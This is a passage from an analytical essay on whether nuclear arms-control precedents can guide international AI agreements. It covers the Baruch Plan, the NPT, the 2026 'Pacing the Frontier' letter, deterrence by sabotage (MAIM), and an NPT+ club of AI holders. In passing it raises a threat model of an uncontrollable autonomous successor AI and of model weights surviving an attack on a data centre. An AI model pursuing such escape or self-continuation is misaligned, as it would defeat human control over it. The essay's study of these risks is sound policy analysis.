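Even if the break-in at Hugging Face had frightened governments much more, the United States and China would still have had to agree on terms, and someone would have had to deal with anyone who broke them. The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed in 1946, less than a year and a half after Hiroshima.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the US State Department. They assumed that inspection alone could not work, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with military uses. Countries would keep their power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed.

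Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the plan changed after President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present it at the United Nations. Baruch returned mining and refining to private companies, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. His plan would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, said at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, both unknown to the Americans. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have to reveal both before the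 United States decided whether to continue.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish its own violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. At the time, only the United States had any bombs. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

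The long quarrel over the veto was mostly irrelevant because, as critics said at the time, the other countries could go to war against a country that broke the treaty whatever the Security Council decided. Inspection was a much harder problem. Stalin would have seen any system thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his state's survival. Whole-lab inspection of AI companies raises a milder form of this problem.

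Zaidi and Dafoe don't think better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Mutual vulnerability

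The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT 22 years after Baruch's speech. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025), as summarised by Hatz, think the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, but that dominance had gone by the 1960s.

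Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that a country that can destroy its enemy even after suffering a surprise attack gains little from another thousand warheads. But each new nuclear state was a potential problem for both superpowers. Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay describes a "tacit partnership" between them to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with serious negotiations starting in Geneva in 1965.

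This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single case. By 1965 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and China had tested a bomb, so vulnerability was not the only change. The NPT also required little of the superpowers. It restricted other countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their own long-range missiles until 1972. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. MIRI's draft agreement would require the United States and China to accept such a restriction, so mutual vulnerability might be necessary for such a treaty but not sufficient.

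The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not change this, although it could put weapons of mass destruction within many more people's reach. If he is right, both governments have a reason to keep dangerous AI from third parties, similar to the shared interest behind the NPT. Hendrycks and colleagues are less sure that nuclear vulnerability will last. They suggest that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile shield good enough to block retaliation.

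An autonomous successor would create another kind of vulnerability, because it would endanger both countries whoever built it, even if China had not caught up. But this vulnerability affects policy only if leaders believe in it. Boudreaux and colleagues consider a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and what they would gain from restraint.

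In AI, the present looks more like 1946 than 1968, because the United States is ahead and wants to stay there. Its lead in models is much shorter than its lead in bombs was. The best Chinese open-weight models trail by months, whereas the first Soviet nuclear test came four years after the first American one. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The American lead in chips could last into the 2030s, which gives Washington a better reason to hold out against an agreement.

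### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the leading AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and said slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. OpenAI also backed an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone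 to slow down yet.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter and the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs another laboratory.

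The signatories were a small but senior minority of the industry. An early tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data centre, was notably absent.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter far too soft. He objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, and he doubted that security measures could contain machines that improve themselves. Thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate, since a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues instead that faster progress could be more stable, because the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when governments may misjudge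 one another. Her argument holds only if the world is safer once such AI exists, which people who fear a successor deny.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement then needs penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. But if each side believes that racing will probably produce a system nobody can control, it would rather stop, provided the other stops too. In that case, each side mainly needs proof that the other has stopped. Governments that believed the successor argument would therefore need good inspectors more than sanctions, while governments that saw AI mainly as a source of power would need both.

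### The American and Chinese positions

The US government has shown little interest in joining such a regime or enforcing one. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Three months later, the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation". The institute describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race.

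In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. But Axios reported that American policymakers, like the laboratories, feared China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. That fear leaves some room for a treaty, because a limit on both countries would not put the United States behind. When the government restricted rented chips in November, it still said that one of its aims was to promote American technology around the world.

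China's official position sounds more favourable. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. He also warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. But such an organisation would not necessarily limit anyone's training runs, and Li's warning also applies to chip controls.

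China says that the United States and Russia have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut their nuclear forces first, and Arms Control Today observes that Beijing has long used this to justify avoiding serious negotiations. China might well say the same about computing power, of which the United States has received about seven times as much as China since 2022. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve that lead, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved the American lead in nuclear weapons, while an equal ceiling on training runs would restrict the United States more, because it has more chips to use.

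### Companies in the lead

Governments controlled and paid for the early nuclear programmes, so Truman and Stalin could have ordered theirs to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep pushing AI forward whatever governments do, which overstates the companies' independence, since governments can regulate them. Regulating them would be expensive, though. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

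Some legislators want the companies to act first. In a September 2026 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to pace development together, because they thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. One obstacle is competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", listed antitrust among the difficulties. Another obstacle is that an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

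Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative whose organisers want AI companies to work alongside governments and security experts. Including companies would give negotiators technical knowledge they lack, but it would also bring in people with a commercial interest in weak limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that companies in powerful states will try to erode any nonproliferation regime so they can sell to the countries it excludes. Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China fit that description.

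### From sanctions to air strikes

The NPT lists no penalties. The IAEA takes its complaints to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Those five are also the only states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. In practice, enforcement depends on what powerful countries are willing to do.

The mildest way to enforce nonproliferation is to stop supplying nuclear technology. Sanctions are harsher, and they helped persuade Libya to give up its programme but have not disarmed North Korea. Sabotage goes further. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

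Powerful states also tolerate proliferation when it suits them. During the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan, despite that country's bomb programme, because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. States enforcing an AI regime would face similar temptations if an ally built a forbidden computing cluster.

Iran has been through nearly all of these steps. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Iran had already done well over nine-tenths of the work of enriching it for weapons.

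On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned that September. A strategic survey on The Republic of Agora (2025) described proliferation in Iran as a continuing risk. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In early July, Arms Control Today reported that fighting was undermining American and Iranian pledges to end the war and restart nuclear talks.

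The inspectors had done their job by measuring the stockpile and reporting it. Two governments, one of which has never joined the NPT, then attacked Iran without the Security Council's authorisation. The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of material it had already enriched. Bombing a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips, but copies of the model's weights might survive somewhere inspectors were no longer allowed to visit.

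### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers will threaten one another with sabotage whether or not they sign a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which a nuclear attack would have drawn devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, rivals would disable any project that looked like an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They might begin by spying and covertly interfering with a training run, then attack the computers in the data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself.

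A rival has reason to act against the project whether or not its developers keep control of their system. Losing control would endanger every country, while keeping it may let their government dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that large AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers. To keep that position stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

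The attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that no government has to trust another or wait for a treaty. But the comparison with mutual assured destruction has an important weakness, because MAIM requires a government to strike first, on a guess about what a training run will produce, rather than retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. A mistake would mean an unprovoked attack on a major power.

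Another problem is whether a threat to attack a rival's AI project would be credible. The air strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres today, the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, but sabotage may only slow a project down, and the victim can respond by hiding or dispersing its chips.

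Hatz's review also includes a nearly opposite proposal by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If a country's threat worked, the threat would protect its data centres from the sabotage on which MAIM depends. The two kinds of threat can't both be fully effective, and a government under pressure is likely to prefer the one that protects its own infrastructure.

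RAND published an assessment of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), within weeks of the proposal. Mueller has since helped to develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to avoid strategic disasters and keep its options open however AI develops, rather than concentrate on winning the race or try to slow it. This strategy would require much less of China than a treaty would. It would also leave developers to choose the safeguards against the risk of a successor.

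### A club of holders

Agreement is easier if the great powers keep the technology and deny it to everyone else, which is roughly how the NPT treats nuclear weapons. The obvious objection is that this locks in their lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a proposal that preserves one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals. Countries such as India and Brazil are unlikely to see such an arrangement as fair either.

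Emery-Xu and colleagues accept the objection but still think such a club may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. Under their version, "NPT+", a few states would hold the most advanced AI, keep it from others, and agree on norms for using it. The excluded states would receive economic compensation, which could include using the AI over a network without having the weights.

They give practical reasons for starting there. Powerful states are more willing to support rules that protect their position than rules that limit it. Tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get a bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first. They admit that dividing the world into haves and have-nots is probably unavoidable. Nuclear have-nots mostly gave up a weapon they had little use for,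 so AI have-nots would need considerably more generous compensation.

NPT+ also depends on the holders behaving well, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say when that would be enough. Suppose developers learn to align one class of AI systems, and systems outside that class are only slightly more capable. The holders would then have little reason to take further risks, just as a nuclear power gains little from extra warheads. But if greater risks keep bringing greater rewards, limiting the technology to a few holders only postpones the disaster. The successor argument assumes something close to the second case, so people who accept it can't rely on NPT+ unless they expect alignment to be solved soon.

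For that situation, Emery-Xu and colleagues would reconsider an international monopoly on the most advanced AI, which is essentially what Oppenheimer's group proposed for atomic energy. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system that limits every country, but governments would have to give up some sovereignty, which neither superpower was prepared to do in 1946. AI is already far more useful to its owners than nuclear technology was then.

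### The nuclear regime in 2026

The nuclear regime that AI planners would be copying is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. The NPT's 2026 review conference failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China. It argues that cooperation between the superpowers sustained the whole nonproliferation regime and that their rivalry is now eroding it. Eoin McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that arms control has returned as a possible inspiration for AI just as several arms control treaties have collapsed.

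Most of this damage is to restraint among the countries that already have nuclear weapons. New START limited the US and Russian arsenals but did not directly stop other countries from building their own. There are still nine nuclear states, as there were after North Korea's first test in 2006, and IAEA inspectors still work in most of the world. A regime meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists could survive a similar decline for a long time, but one meant to prevent a successor could not, because it depends most on restraint by the most advanced countries.

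The decline could still spread to the rest of the regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. They expect countries such as Ukraine to consider building their own nuclear weapons as those guarantees weaken. Others may notice that the United States has bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them.

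Great powers can still reach an agreement when relations between them are bad. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the NPT in July 1968, American troops were fighting in Vietnam against an army that Moscow was helping to arm.
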